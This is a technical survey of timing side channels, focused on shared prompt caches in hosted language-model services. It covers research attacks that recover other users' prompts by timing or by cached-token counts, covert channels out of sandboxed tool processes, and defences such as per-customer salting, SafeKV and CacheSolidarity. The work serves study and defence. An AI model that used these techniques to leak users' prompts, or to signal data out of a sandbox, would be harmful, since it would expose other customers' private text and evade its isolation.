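# Timing side channels in sandboxed machine learning systems and their countermeasures

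## How a difference in time becomes a leak

A timing side channel is an unintended leak in which the time an operation takes reveals something about data the observer isn't allowed to read. Computers take longer to process some inputs than others, mostly because engineers have made the common cases fast, and someone who times the work can sometimes infer the input. Cryptographers have dealt with this problem for thirty years. Hosted AI models create new opportunities for these leaks because they process different users' private text on shared machines and often run programs that no person has read.

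A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers send it prompts and receive answers over a network. The processors are expensive, so providers serve many customers from the same ones. Customers who share hardware or a service in this way are called tenants. Many hosted models also start other programs, called tool processes, to do part of their work. A tool process might be a browser, or a code interpreter that runs a script the model has written. Since such a script may be faulty or hostile, the provider confines it to a sandbox, which is a restricted environment such as a container, a small virtual machine or a language runtime.

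A sandbox limits which files, memory and network addresses the code inside can reach, but it does not by itself hide how long operations take. *Software-based Side-Channel Attacks and Defenses in Restricted Environments* (Schwarz, 2019) describes timing attacks that researchers ran from JavaScript inside an ordinary browser, and others that crossed the boundary between two virtual machines. These attacks bypassed the isolation in both settings even though it worked as its designers intended.

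Two cooperating parties can use the same physical effects as a covert channel, which is a timing or other effect used deliberately to pass information they are not allowed to exchange. Suppose a tool process has read a confidential document and has no network access. It could keep the processor busy to signal a 1 and sit idle to signal a 0, while a second process on the same machine timed its own work and recorded the bits. The sender can make the signal as large as the hardware allows, repeat it and add an error-correcting code. The victim of a side channel does none of this, so a covert channel will often survive noise that would ruin a side channel on the same hardware.

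### From confinement to cryptography

Covert channels were described before side channels. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program would not pass the data to its owner. Most of the escape routes Lampson listed were files, messages and the like, but in the last one the program varied how much it computed and how often it used the disk, and another process read the data from the system's overall performance. Lampson called such routes covert channels and conceded that this one was noisy, but argued that a suitable code would get the information through as long as the effect was not zero. In 1975 Steven Lipner considered, as a remedy, showing each program a virtual time that depended only on its own activity. The difficulty, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, is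 that users also have a sense of time outside the system.

Tom Van Vleck, who worked on the Multics operating system, recalls on the Multicians website that in about 1976 his colleague Bob Mullen showed him a timing channel between two processes on a busy machine at MIT. A few days earlier, Van Vleck had told Mullen that such channels were too slow and noisy to matter. The sender either read or did not read certain pages of a public file, and the receiver timed its own reads to find out which pages were already in memory. When someone typed into the sender, the receiver printed the same text a few seconds later, with an occasional wrong letter.

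Those two programs were written to cooperate, but *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that a program could leak just as badly without cooperating. Common encryption software worked through its secret key bit by bit and did an extra multiplication whenever the bit was 1. An attacker who already knows the first few bits can calculate, for each of many messages, how long the next step would take if the next bit were 1, and subtract that from the measured total. The remaining times vary less from message to message if the guess is right, and more if it is wrong. With 250 timings on a 120 MHz Pentium, this comparison favoured the right guess in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, and the attacker can soon detect a mistake because later guesses no longer fit the timings. In 2003 Brumley and Boneh extracted private keys from a web server across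 a local network (*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*), which disproved the belief that only smartcards and similar weak devices were at risk.

### What a timing leak needs

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) set out minimum criteria for a timing channel between two processes. Both must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource and to a time reference such as a real-time clock. The sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits, and the two need some way to start and stay synchronized. Kemmerer was describing cooperating processes. For a side channel, where the victim does not cooperate, the criteria reduce to three: a duration that depends on the secret, a way for the observer to affect or watch the operation, and a clock to measure the duration.

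A program's running time can depend on a secret for many reasons, most of which are not visible in its source code. *Clockwork* (Bastys, Balliu and colleagues, 2020) lists four for a program that chooses between two paths based on a secret. One path may contain more work. It may use data that are already in the processor's cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, while the other path has to fetch them from main memory. It may trigger a clean-up of unused memory. Or it may call a function that the runtime has already compiled. According to Schwarz, any optimisation with a visible effect on performance leaks information if it depends on the data. Prompt caches are such an optimisation, because they let a provider skip work on text that it has processed recently.

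The observer also needs some way to time the operation. A tenant of a hosted model can send a request and time the reply. A program that shares a processor with another can time its own work and detect when the other slows it down, even if the two exchange nothing. An observer who can also choose the inputs can learn much more. In one of Kocher's examples, which involves a secret prime number p, the software took an average of 42.1 microseconds to reduce a message modulo p when the message was smaller than p, and 73.9 microseconds when it was between p and 2p. The observer can therefore use the timings for well-chosen messages to tell whether p is above or below given values, and so narrow the range that contains it.

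An adversary can exploit these differences only with a clock, which can be anything that advances at a steady enough rate. Since the leak needs all three ingredients, a defender can target any one of them. Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues, in *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks* (2019), sort the defences into two groups on this basis. One group changes the system, for example by writing software whose running time does not depend on secrets. The other leaves the system unchanged and removes the adversary's clock or makes it less precise, which does not reduce performance.

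### Outside the service and inside the sandbox

Whether the second group is any use depends on where the observer sits.

An outside observer sends requests over the network and records when the responses arrive, using a clock on the observer's own machine. The provider cannot alter that clock. It can only change how the work runs and when it sends a response. For this reason, Vasilikos and colleagues restrict the claim for coarse clocks to adversaries on the same platform as the victim. The outside observer's measurements are noisier, however, because each one includes network travel time and any time spent in a queue.

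Unlike a remote attacker, code inside a sandbox runs close to what it is timing, sometimes on the same processor, and no network adds noise to its measurements. But it must use a clock that the sandbox provides or one it can build itself. Schwarz notes that on ordinary x86 processors, any program can by default read a high-resolution counter with a single unprivileged instruction. A provider can withhold that counter or supply a less precise clock, but security then depends on whether the code can find a substitute.

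Bastys and colleagues study a case between these two. Their attacker writes an app that runs on someone else's server, handles a user's private data there and sends messages out. The attacker sees when the messages arrive but doesn't know when the program started. If the app branches on a secret and then sends a single message, the attacker learns nothing from its arrival time, because a late message might come from a slow branch or a late start. If the app sends one message before the branch and another after it, the attacker can learn the secret from the time between them. So a sandbox that lets code communicate with the outside world can leak secrets to someone with a clock outside, even if the clock inside is useless. A tenant who times a hosted model has an easier job, because the tenant knows when they sent the request.

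### The scales involved

The time differences span about six orders of magnitude. A processor waits about one nanosecond for data in its nearest cache and roughly 100 nanoseconds for data it has to fetch from main memory. Kocher's arithmetic differences were tens of microseconds on 1990s hardware. A cached prompt saves tens or hundreds of milliseconds, depending on its length, the model and the hardware. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that on an otherwise idle server with an Nvidia L40S processor, requests queued behind a prompt finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier when 1,024 of its tokens (word fragments) were already in the cache.

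A remote attacker can exploit a time difference only if it is large enough to measure over the network. In *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, Crosby, Riedi and Wallach (2007) designed filters that reduce the effect of jitter, the random variation in network delay. They could measure events to within 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet, and to about 100 nanoseconds at best on a local network. According to slides from a Chaos Computer Club congress, they detected a 30-microsecond difference over the internet with 1,000 measurements. The delay from a single cache miss is far below the internet limit, which is why attacks on processor caches usually start from code on the same machine. The saving Sun and Xiao measured is at least 680 times that limit, so for prompt caches, varying load on the server is usually a bigger obstacle than the network.

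### How many measurements it takes

A difference smaller than the noise can still leak, because averages are steadier than single readings. Suppose an observer takes n readings in each of two conditions, say with a text known to be absent from the cache and with a text that may be present. Let the true difference between the two means be Δ, and let single readings scatter around their mean with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent readings has a standard error of σ/√n. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), because the variances add. If the observer wants Δ to be z standard errors wide, then Δ = zσ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

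n = 2(zσ/Δ)²

If the difference Δ is 40 milliseconds, the noise σ is 100 milliseconds and z = 3, then zσ/Δ is 7.5. Twice the square of that gives n, about 113 readings per condition, or 226 in all. Doubling the noise to 200 milliseconds or halving the difference to 20 milliseconds quadruples n to 450.

At z = 3, noise alone would produce a gap of 40 milliseconds or more in the expected direction about once in 740 attempts if there were no real difference. But an observer deciding between "cached" and "not cached" should put the cut-off halfway, at 20 milliseconds, and would then be wrong about 7% of the time in either case, assuming normally distributed averages. Reducing that error rate to roughly 0.1% requires z = 6, which again means 450 readings per condition.

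In the formula, the number of timings an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise, so defenders have long hoped to protect systems by adding random delays. Kocher calculated that if 1,000 timings suffice when the natural variation is 10 milliseconds, a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the requirement to about ten million. The delay would also make each operation take several seconds longer on average, and Kocher still did not consider the protection adequate by the standards of cryptography.

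Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, timed cached and uncached prompts on a model server that real users were also using. The difference in time divided by the noise, Δ/σ (Cohen's d), was 0.78 with only the ordinary traffic and fell to 0.21 when two artificial clients kept the server busy. At z = 3, the formula gives about 30 and 405 readings per condition. An attack may therefore need about fourteen times as many readings on a loaded server as on a quiet one, though an attacker who can wait for a quiet hour avoids most of the increase.

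All of this assumes that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others. On a shared server it often is not, since a burst of traffic slows every request that arrives during it. Even weak dependence can greatly reduce the information in a set of readings. If the readings within a condition all share a correlation of 0.05, and the two conditions are measured at separate times, 113 readings give only about as much information as 17 independent ones. Taking more readings from the same stretch could never raise that number above 20. Abu Bakar's data show something similar. With one artificial client sending short requests, the average ratio was only 0.06, but it varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.71) that individual runs could show a strong signal or a reversed one. Abu Bakar suspects that the client's on-and-off rhythm lined up with the probes differently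 each time. Dependence can also help the observer. If readings alternate quickly between the two conditions, a slow drift in load affects both similarly and largely cancels.

In *Time Trial*, Mayer and Sandin describe real network jitter as skewed, with several peaks, so a few very slow responses can distort an average. Filters like those of Crosby and colleagues exist for this reason. The formula applies to simple averaging and doesn't set a minimum number of readings for every attack, so an observer with a better statistic may need far fewer than it gives.

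An observer cannot always repeat the measurement. Kocher's attack fails if the victim picks a new secret exponent for every operation, because the timings then no longer concern the same secret. With a prompt cache, the server stores the text of the observer's own request, so a second try from the same account may only detect the entry created by the first.

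## How shared prompt caches reveal other users' prompts

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In the prefill phase, it processes all of the prompt's tokens and produces the first token of the answer. In the decoding phase, it produces the rest, one token at a time. The user receives nothing until prefill ends, so a long prompt normally means a long time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token. Prompt caching speeds up only prefill. It shortens TTFT when the server has recently processed the same text, which may have come from another customer if customers share the cache.

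### What the cache stores

During prefill, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called its key and its value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to compute how relevant the earlier token is, and the value supplies the information from that token. The server stores the keys and values in memory as the KV cache. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of the KV cache at roughly one megabyte per token. A server with a prompt cache keeps this data after finishing the answer instead of discarding it. When a new prompt begins with the same text, the server loads the stored keys and values and computes only the remainder.

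The beginning has to be identical because a token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it, but not on those after it. So the two "do"s in "How do you do?" have different keys and values. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one user asks the model to act as an IT expert and explain how to install Windows, and another sends the same words but ends with "Linux". The server can reuse everything up to the last word. But it can't reuse any of "Translate this sentence into English" for "Help me translate this sentence into English", because the two differ from the first token on.

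vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, look for matches in different ways. vLLM divides the prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. Two blocks therefore get the same label only if everything before them also agrees. SGLang stores prompts in a tree that branches where they diverge, so a match can end at any token. By default neither program takes account of who sent the prompt, as Addagada (2026) points out in *Governing the KV Cache*. According to *Mirage* (2026), commercial services now depend on this kind of reuse for much of their speed.

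*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much time a match saves. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, which an Nvidia A100 processor at full speed completes in 45 microseconds. Loading the stored key and value instead takes about 0.35 microseconds. The saving grows with the length of the match, and for 2,119 tokens it comes to about 95 milliseconds by this estimate. Addagada timed a shared beginning of that length on an A100, with a model of about the same size, and the TTFT fell from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. This drop of about 117 milliseconds is somewhat larger than the estimate, as one would expect, because the estimate assumes that the processor runs at full speed.

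### From a fast answer to somebody else's text

If a provider keeps one cache for all its customers, an attacker can test whether somebody has already sent a certain text. The attacker sends that text and another of the same length that nobody else can have sent, then compares the times to first token (TTFTs). If the response to the first text starts clearly sooner, the server has probably processed that text before.

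A cache hit reveals that some customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. It does not reveal which customer, although that is easier to guess when fewer customers share the cache. The information can be valuable even without the customer's identity. Song and colleagues give the example of an investment firm that uses a model to analyse a company's financial statements. A competitor with the same statements could find out that someone is studying them.

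Recovering a text the attacker does not have is harder, but because the cache matches prefixes, the attacker can guess one token at a time, starting from a known beginning and keeping each guess that produces a hit. With C candidates at each of n positions, this takes at most C × n guesses. If the cache compared only whole prompts, the attacker would have to guess the whole text at once, which could take Cⁿ guesses. For 100 candidates and 20 positions, the maximum is 2,000 guesses with prefix matching and 10⁴⁰ without it.

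Guessing a prompt one token at a time works only if the server reveals a match for each additional token. vLLM by default caches prompts in blocks of 16 tokens, so the attacker has to get all 16 right before the response time changes. Addagada calculates that a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁸³ combinations. But most business software puts private details in a fixed template that any of its users can learn. If only an eight-digit account number is unknown, there are at most 100 million possibilities, and checking whether anyone has recently asked about a particular account takes one guess.

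Addagada estimates that the check takes one request, which is optimistic for a remote attacker. By Song and colleagues' calculations, one more matching block of 16 tokens saves only about 0.7 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, which an attacker could rarely detect from a single measurement over the internet. The leak is much easier to detect if a long stretch of known text follows the account number, because the right number extends the match through all of that text.

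### What limits the attacker

Servers keep cached text only briefly. When memory runs short, they typically discard the least recently used entries, so text is removed sooner on a busy server. Song and colleagues cite documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic that puts the lifetime of an unused entry at around five minutes. An attacker has to finish within that window or wait for the victim to send the text again.

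The attacker's own requests are harder to deal with, because the server caches them too. Averaging repeated measurements therefore fails unless the attacker can clear the cache between measurements and get the victim's text cached again. If the attacker is guessing the prompt one token at a time, a wrong guess will look right the second time it is tried, and accepting one wrong token makes the rest of the recovered prompt wrong.

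Noise can hide a short match unless the attacker averages many readings. Song and colleagues report that one cached token saves only about 0.45 milliseconds, even on a 70-billion-parameter model. If single readings scatter by 10 milliseconds, the formula for simple averaging requires nearly 9,000 readings per condition at z = 3. Longer matches are easier to detect, and *CacheSolidarity* (2026) lists match length, model size, server load and hardware as the factors that decide whether an attack is feasible.

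Finally, the secret has to be guessable. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) bounds the attacker's chance of success. If no candidate has a probability above 2^−η, an attacker who tests B candidates and makes one last guess succeeds with probability at most (B + 1)/2^η. For a random 128-bit key that the server matches only as a whole, a million tests give a chance of about 3 in 10³³. Randomness offers much less protection if the attacker can confirm the key one part at a time. A random string of 32 letters and digits has about 10⁵⁷ possible values, but if each character were a separate token and each match were visible, 62 × 32 = 1,984 guesses would be enough.

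### The first attacks

Song and colleagues reported the problem to developers and providers in September 2024, after building a complete attack in their laboratory. The attack targeted a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every user's message and often treats as a trade secret. They ran a chatbot on their own server with SGLang and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The attacker first chatted with the bot, which put the system prompt into the cache, then sent guesses directly to the underlying model and timed the responses. The attacker cleared earlier guesses from the cache by flooding it with unrelated requests, which took about five seconds each time. Repeated readings were possible because the attacker could reload the system prompt at will.

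On a single reading, their classifier recognised 88% of one-token hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits. Combining ten readings improved these rates to 99% and 0.3%. They trained a smaller model to propose likely tokens, using other system prompts from the same public collection as the 200 targets. The full attack reached a recovery accuracy of 89.0% and averaged 5.57 guesses and 111.46 requests per recovered token.

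That 89% refers to tokens, not whole prompts. The attack recovered an average of 11.58 tokens from each of the hundred prompts on which it did best. The longest recovery was 81 tokens, which took 10,260 requests. The attack usually stopped because the guessing model ran out of good candidates, not because the timings were unclear. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) objected that the attack ran without internet delays, relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect and needed to clear the cache. They considered the attack unlikely to threaten real services in that form.

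At about the same time, Wu and colleagues found a way to avoid the noise. To make the best use of its cache, SGLang could first serve the waiting requests that had the most text already in the cache. The attacker could therefore identify a correct guess by seeing which answer came back first. On a laboratory server with a 13-billion-parameter model, this recovered all or part of the private input in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the template, and in 95% with no background knowledge. When the template was known, 60 requests were enough to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height.

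Better guesses reduce the number of requests such attacks need. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the same ordering effect on their own SGLang server, but trained the guessing model on questions from the victim's field, with extra weight on technical terms that are hard to predict. The average number of requests per token fell from 240.81 to 19.29 for financial questions, but only from 41.99 to 21.60 for one set of medical questions. On that medical set, a guessing model trained on finance did worse than one with no special training, needing 51.90 requests per token.

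Some services also keep a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough in meaning. An attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's exact words. A hit takes milliseconds, while a miss can take several seconds. Song and colleagues probed a local chatbot with such a cache to find out whether anyone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. One probe detected 81.4% of such questions, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%. Because the matching is looser, the five probes also produced false alarms for 15.2% of questions about the same person but a different illness.

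In one experiment, Song and colleagues wrote a document summariser that sent every user's files to DeepSeek's live service under a single developer account, as such applications usually do. Posing as one user, they tried to tell which of 200 known documents another user had submitted, and were right 89% of the time, with 5% false alarms. The documents were 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, so each cache hit saved a lot of computation. They also timed repeated requests to eleven commercial services in August 2024 and found signs of caching in seven. This test can show that a service caches prompts, but not that different customers share the cache.

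### An audit of seventeen providers

Gu and colleagues designed an audit to answer that second question and ran it on 17 providers' live services in September and October 2024. In one procedure, their "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each counting as one token, and their "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. In the other, the attacker sent a fresh random prompt, which could not be in any cache. They measured the time to first token (TTFT) 250 times for each procedure, in random order.

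If a provider does not share its cache between the two accounts, both sets of timings come from the same distribution. The audit tests this null hypothesis with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible response time, the test compares the share of answers in each set that had arrived by then, and takes the largest gap, D, in the direction of faster hits. With 250 timings in each set, the probability that chance alone produces a gap of D or more is about e^(−250D²). The audit set the threshold for this probability, the p-value, at 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a gap of about 27 percentage points, and used a stricter threshold wherever it ran several tests on the same service. False alarms were therefore very unlikely, but the audit could miss weaker signs of caching.

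The researchers tested for caching first between two requests from the same user, then between users in one organisation, and finally between unconnected users. They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, and seven of those shared a cache between unconnected users: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. Caches for OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were shared only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

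A single timing can be unreliable even when 250 timings show a statistically clear difference, so Gu and colleagues calculated the average precision of a detector that labels individual requests as hits. The detector scored around 0.8 on most services, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Its score was fairly stable for prompts of 1,000 tokens or more and fell towards chance for very short ones. On Fireworks, the score had no clear relationship with model size, perhaps because providers run large models on more hardware. Caching was detectable on the two embedding services only after the victim had sent the prompt 25 times, which suggests that these services spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

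The audit's negative results are weaker evidence than its positive ones. DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens that came from the cache, so Gu and colleagues knew their prompts were hitting it, but their test found no timing difference. Song's team may have been able to detect a difference because they used much longer documents. The counts also confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. For a provider that reported no counts, a negative result could mean either that it did not cache prompts or that cache hits were too hard to detect from timing.

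Gu and colleagues also concluded from timing that OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small is a decoder-only Transformer, assuming it is a Transformer at all. OpenAI had not published this. In a decoder-only Transformer, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so stored work for the beginning of a prompt can be reused when the ending changes. In an encoder Transformer, each token draws on the whole text, so a new ending alters the results for every earlier token and the stored work cannot be reused. The embedding model answered faster when only the beginning of a prompt matched an earlier one, and it still returned a different result for each ending, so it was not repeating a stored answer.

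The auditors tried to extract unknown prompts token by token but failed, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token and could not repeat a measurement without hitting the cache entry left by their own earlier request. They told the providers about the results in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the leak in its embedding service before the audit was published.

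### How gateways bring the sharing back

Providers that separate caches usually do so by organisation or account. This does not protect strangers from each other when they reach the provider through the same account. OpenRouter, for example, is a popular gateway to models from many providers. It normally forwards its customers' requests under its own credentials, so each provider treats them all as one organisation.

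In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested the consequences on live services in November and December 2025 and presented the results in May 2026. Fahey tested one model each from Fireworks, Groq and OpenAI, and accessed each model in three ways: directly, through OpenRouter with the gateway's pooled credentials, and through OpenRouter with the user's own provider keys. For each route, the simulated victim and attacker used either the same account or two different ones, giving six set-ups per provider. Each set-up produced 250 pairs of timings with prompts of 4,096 tokens. In the expected cache hits, the first 3,891 tokens matched. The threshold was again 10⁻⁸. The results for two different accounts were as follows.

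| Provider | Direct access | Gateway's pooled credentials | User's own keys through the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | p = 0.61 | p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | p = 0.61 |
| Groq | p = 0.0083 | p = 0.0017; cached tokens reported in 100% of cases | p = 0.69 |
| OpenAI | p = 0.69 | p = 0.61; cached tokens reported in 4.8% of cases | p = 0.16 |

Fireworks gives the clearest timing evidence. Its p-value for pooled credentials corresponds to a gap of about 37 percentage points between the two sets of response times, although the averages differed by only 42 milliseconds. On direct access, the same method detected caching within a single account, so the lack of a difference between two accounts is evidence that Fireworks kept the accounts separate. The difference between accounts also disappeared when gateway users supplied their own keys, so the gateway's shared credentials were responsible, not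 the routing of requests through it.

Timing alone would not have revealed the cache sharing at Groq and OpenAI. Both providers also report how many prompt tokens came from the cache, because cached tokens are billed at a lower price. By this count, every probe sent to Groq through the pooled credentials found the other user's text. OpenAI's hit rate was 4.8%, far below the 50% threshold that Fahey had set for a positive result. But the prompts were random, so a match was very unlikely to be a coincidence, and even a few hits mean that the separation between users was incomplete.

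A cached-token count therefore reveals a cache hit without any timing measurement, and network noise and server load do not affect it. Timings can even be misleading about whether a cache is in use. When one account repeated its own prompts to Groq directly, hits took longer on average than misses (0.77 against 0.46 seconds), although the counts confirmed that the cache was working. Hiding the time difference, for instance by delaying cached answers, would achieve little if the response still included the count. Gu and colleagues could also read the server's own timings in response headers at more than half of the services they tested.

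### Later measurements

Sun and colleagues used these counts in August 2026 to measure how common the problem is among gateways. In their four-request test, Alice sends a long random text, Bob sends the same text from another account, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends a different one. If the counts are zero, positive, positive and zero, Bob has read an entry that Alice created. They installed five open-source gateways and connected them to the live services of OpenAI and Anthropic, with both customers behind one provider credential. All five gateways leaked with both providers. In their standard configurations, none of them chose the credential based on the customer, so adding more credentials would not by itself have separated customers' cache entries.

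On OpenRouter, the same test found sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 most heavily used closed models. One model showed no sharing on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results and four were not tested. OpenRouter had acknowledged Fahey's report of the problem in late 2025. Prompts must share a long beginning, usually 1,024 tokens, but this does little to hinder an attacker. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor put lengthy standing instructions before the user's request, and all 17 publicly available versions of these instructions that Sun and colleagues examined were long enough for an attacker to use as a known beginning.

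They also recovered an unknown text through a live commercial gateway, which the 2024 audit could not do. The text was a sequence of eight words, each chosen from a list of four, and was stored by a second account of their own that acted as the victim. For the first word, the three wrong guesses each produced a count of 1,126 cached tokens, and the right one produced 1,127. They identified all eight words correctly, which amounts to 16 bits of information. To rule out the possibility that their own guesses had affected the counts, they compared each count with one from a parallel text that only the attacking account had sent, then repeated the whole sequence without the victim account. This took 258 requests and roughly 54 seconds.

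The result depended on favourable conditions. The count had to be exact to a single token, and of eleven versions of the Grok model on one gateway, only one was always that precise, while two reported in steps of 128. Two attempts with eight candidate words stopped early when a wrong guess failed to reach the cache. With the same safeguards, recovering eight words from a list of 2,048 would take an estimated 98,370 requests, though an attacker who tolerates more errors could use fewer. In 380 older measurements of complete responses, which did not include TTFT, timing barely separated cache hits from misses, with a score of 0.518, where 0.5 is chance.

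In all of these tests on live services, the researchers controlled both the victim's and the attacker's accounts. The tests showed that one customer could detect another's text and, in one narrow case, read it, but the researchers did not report any theft of a real customer's prompt.

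## Separating caches and delaying answers

The provider cannot coarsen or stop the clock on a customer's own computer, so it can control only whether a request reuses another customer's cached text and when the answer leaves the server. Separate caches and selective sharing restrict the reuse. Delayed release keeps the cache shared, which still saves the provider computing time, but it hides that saving from the customer.

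### A separate cache for each customer

The simplest defence is to prevent requests from matching another customer's text. A server that labels blocks of tokens with hashes can mix a customer-specific value, called a salt, into the first block's hash. Addagada describes a version in which the server computes the salt from the customer's verified identity and a secret key, so nobody else can reproduce it. Each later hash depends on the one before, so a different salt changes every label in the prompt. Two customers who send the same text therefore get different labels, and neither can find the other's entries. A server that stores prompts in a tree can achieve the same separation by giving each customer a separate root. Salting does not help with a semantic cache, which compares meanings rather than hashes, so the provider has to split the search index by customer.

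vLLM gained an optional salt for each request after the leak received a public vulnerability number, CVE-2025-46570. Commercial providers draw the boundary at different levels. According to *CacheSolidarity*, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Microsoft Azure by subscription and Google by project, while Anthropic recently moved from organisations to workspaces, which are smaller.

Addagada measured the salt's computing time at 1.3 microseconds per request. The main drawback is that customers can't share cached work, so the server must process and store the same text separately for each customer who sends it. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that the amount of reuse lost depends heavily on the traffic. In one set of multi-turn chats, 31% of the material could be reused within a user's own requests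 and 9% between users. In a set of one-off task prompts, none could be reused within a user's own requests and 63% could be reused between users. Separate caches raised the time to first token (TTFT) by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion.

Addagada proposes recovering most of the loss by adding the salt later in the prompt. If all users of an application send the same 2,000-token template followed by 119 private tokens, the server can share the template and salt only what follows. Addagada estimates that this would keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing, or 63% with a template of 1,500 tokens. These figures are extrapolations, and current serving programs have no setting for where to add the salt. An outsider could still test whether somebody had recently used a particular template, which matters if the template is a trade secret.

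Separate caches protect only customers whom the provider can tell apart, so unrelated users behind one gateway account still share a cache. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that providers accept a separation key from whichever layer can distinguish the end users, such as the gateway or the application, and use it as the salt. Dividing the cache more finely reduces reuse.

### Sharing text that a detector has cleared

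SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues built into SGLang, tries to separate only sensitive text. Every new cache entry starts private, and the server records who created it. When another customer's request reaches a private entry, the server stops matching there. A detector examines the text in the background, so nobody waits for its result, and entries that pass become shareable.

The detector works in three stages. Fixed patterns catch email addresses, identity numbers and similar items in about 0.1 milliseconds. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, then checks the prompts that the patterns don't flag, which takes about 120 milliseconds. If the small model's confidence is low, the hosted model classifies the prompt, using the recent conversation as context. Fewer than 8% of requests reached this last stage. In tests, the patterns alone classified 37% to 39% of prompts correctly, and the small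 model about 97%. But on longer prompts where sensitivity depended on context, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50%, while a large model such as DeepSeek-R1 was right more than 90% of the time.

A sensitive entry becomes shareable only if all three stages miss it, so the probability is the product of their miss rates, each measured on the entries that the earlier stages missed. If the patterns miss 60% of sensitive entries, the small model misses 5% of those and the large model misses 20% of the remainder, then 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.6% of sensitive entries become shareable. The large model checks only the doubtful cases, so its miss rate must also count the sensitive entries that the small model confidently clears.

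A monitor can make a shareable entry private again if the ratio of the entry's distinct users to its hits suggests probing. Chu and colleagues describe the trigger inconsistently. In their design it is a sudden rise in the ratio for an entry that previously had one user, but in their security analysis it is a persistently low ratio, because a prober makes many hits from few accounts. In their test, the monitor reduced an attacker's ability to tell hits from misses to chance, but only after the probing had started, so it doesn't stop an attacker who needs a single answer.

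In more than 94% of the periods tested across several models, the attacker could not reliably recognise a sensitive cache hit. On chats with private details, separate caches increased time to first token by 50% for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and by 118% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with full cache sharing. SafeKV reduced those increases to 12% and 34%, and its throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches.

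SafeKV looked less efficient when a competing paper, CacheSolidarity, tested it. CacheSolidarity rebuilt SafeKV from its published description, since the code was not public, and ran the detector's small model on the same processor as the hosted model. The detector then took memory from the cache, and the server sometimes discarded entries before the detector had cleared them. The detector also missed sensitive statements that contained no obvious identifier, such as a remark about picking up insulin every week.

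Even a perfect detector would leave one kind of leak, because an application's choice of harmless text can reveal something about a user's private question. Many applications look up documents related to the question and put them into the prompt. Sun and Xiao built one that used public Wikipedia articles, then tried to tell which of four passages it had retrieved first for another user. An attacker who knew when the user asked could identify the passage in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, against 25% for guessing.

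### Isolating text after suspicious reuse

*CacheSolidarity* presents a system that tracks who reuses text, regardless of what the text means. Each cache entry stores its creator's identity and a flag that is initially off.

Suppose Alice sends a company's standard template followed by her name and account details, and Bob then sends the same template with his own. Bob's request reuses the entries that Alice created for the template, so the server flags the last reused entry. When Carol sends the template with a third name, she can reuse the template too, but at the flagged entry the server checks whether the next matching entry is hers. If it is Alice's or Bob's, the server stops matching and processes the rest of her request from scratch. Alice and Bob can each still reuse their own text. An attacker who tries one name after another can therefore learn from only one guess, because the first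 wrong guess sets the flag and later guesses are slow whether they are right or wrong.

This fails if the first guess is right or if the secret lies in the first block of the prompt, which has no earlier entry for the server to flag. The researchers estimated how often each happens in four public collections of prompts, using a language model to guess the private details. The secret was in the first block for at most 1.35% of prompts, and the first guess was right for 1.5% to 5.0%. Overall, CacheSolidarity protected 96.1% of prompts, and their version of SafeKV protected 97.0%. They conclude that only full separation is reliable where a provider needs absolute security.

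In performance tests with ten simulated users, one of them an attacker, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70% more cached text than separate caches and answered up to 30% faster. On average, it performed within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing. The difference comes from harmless text that the server isolates only because two people have used it.

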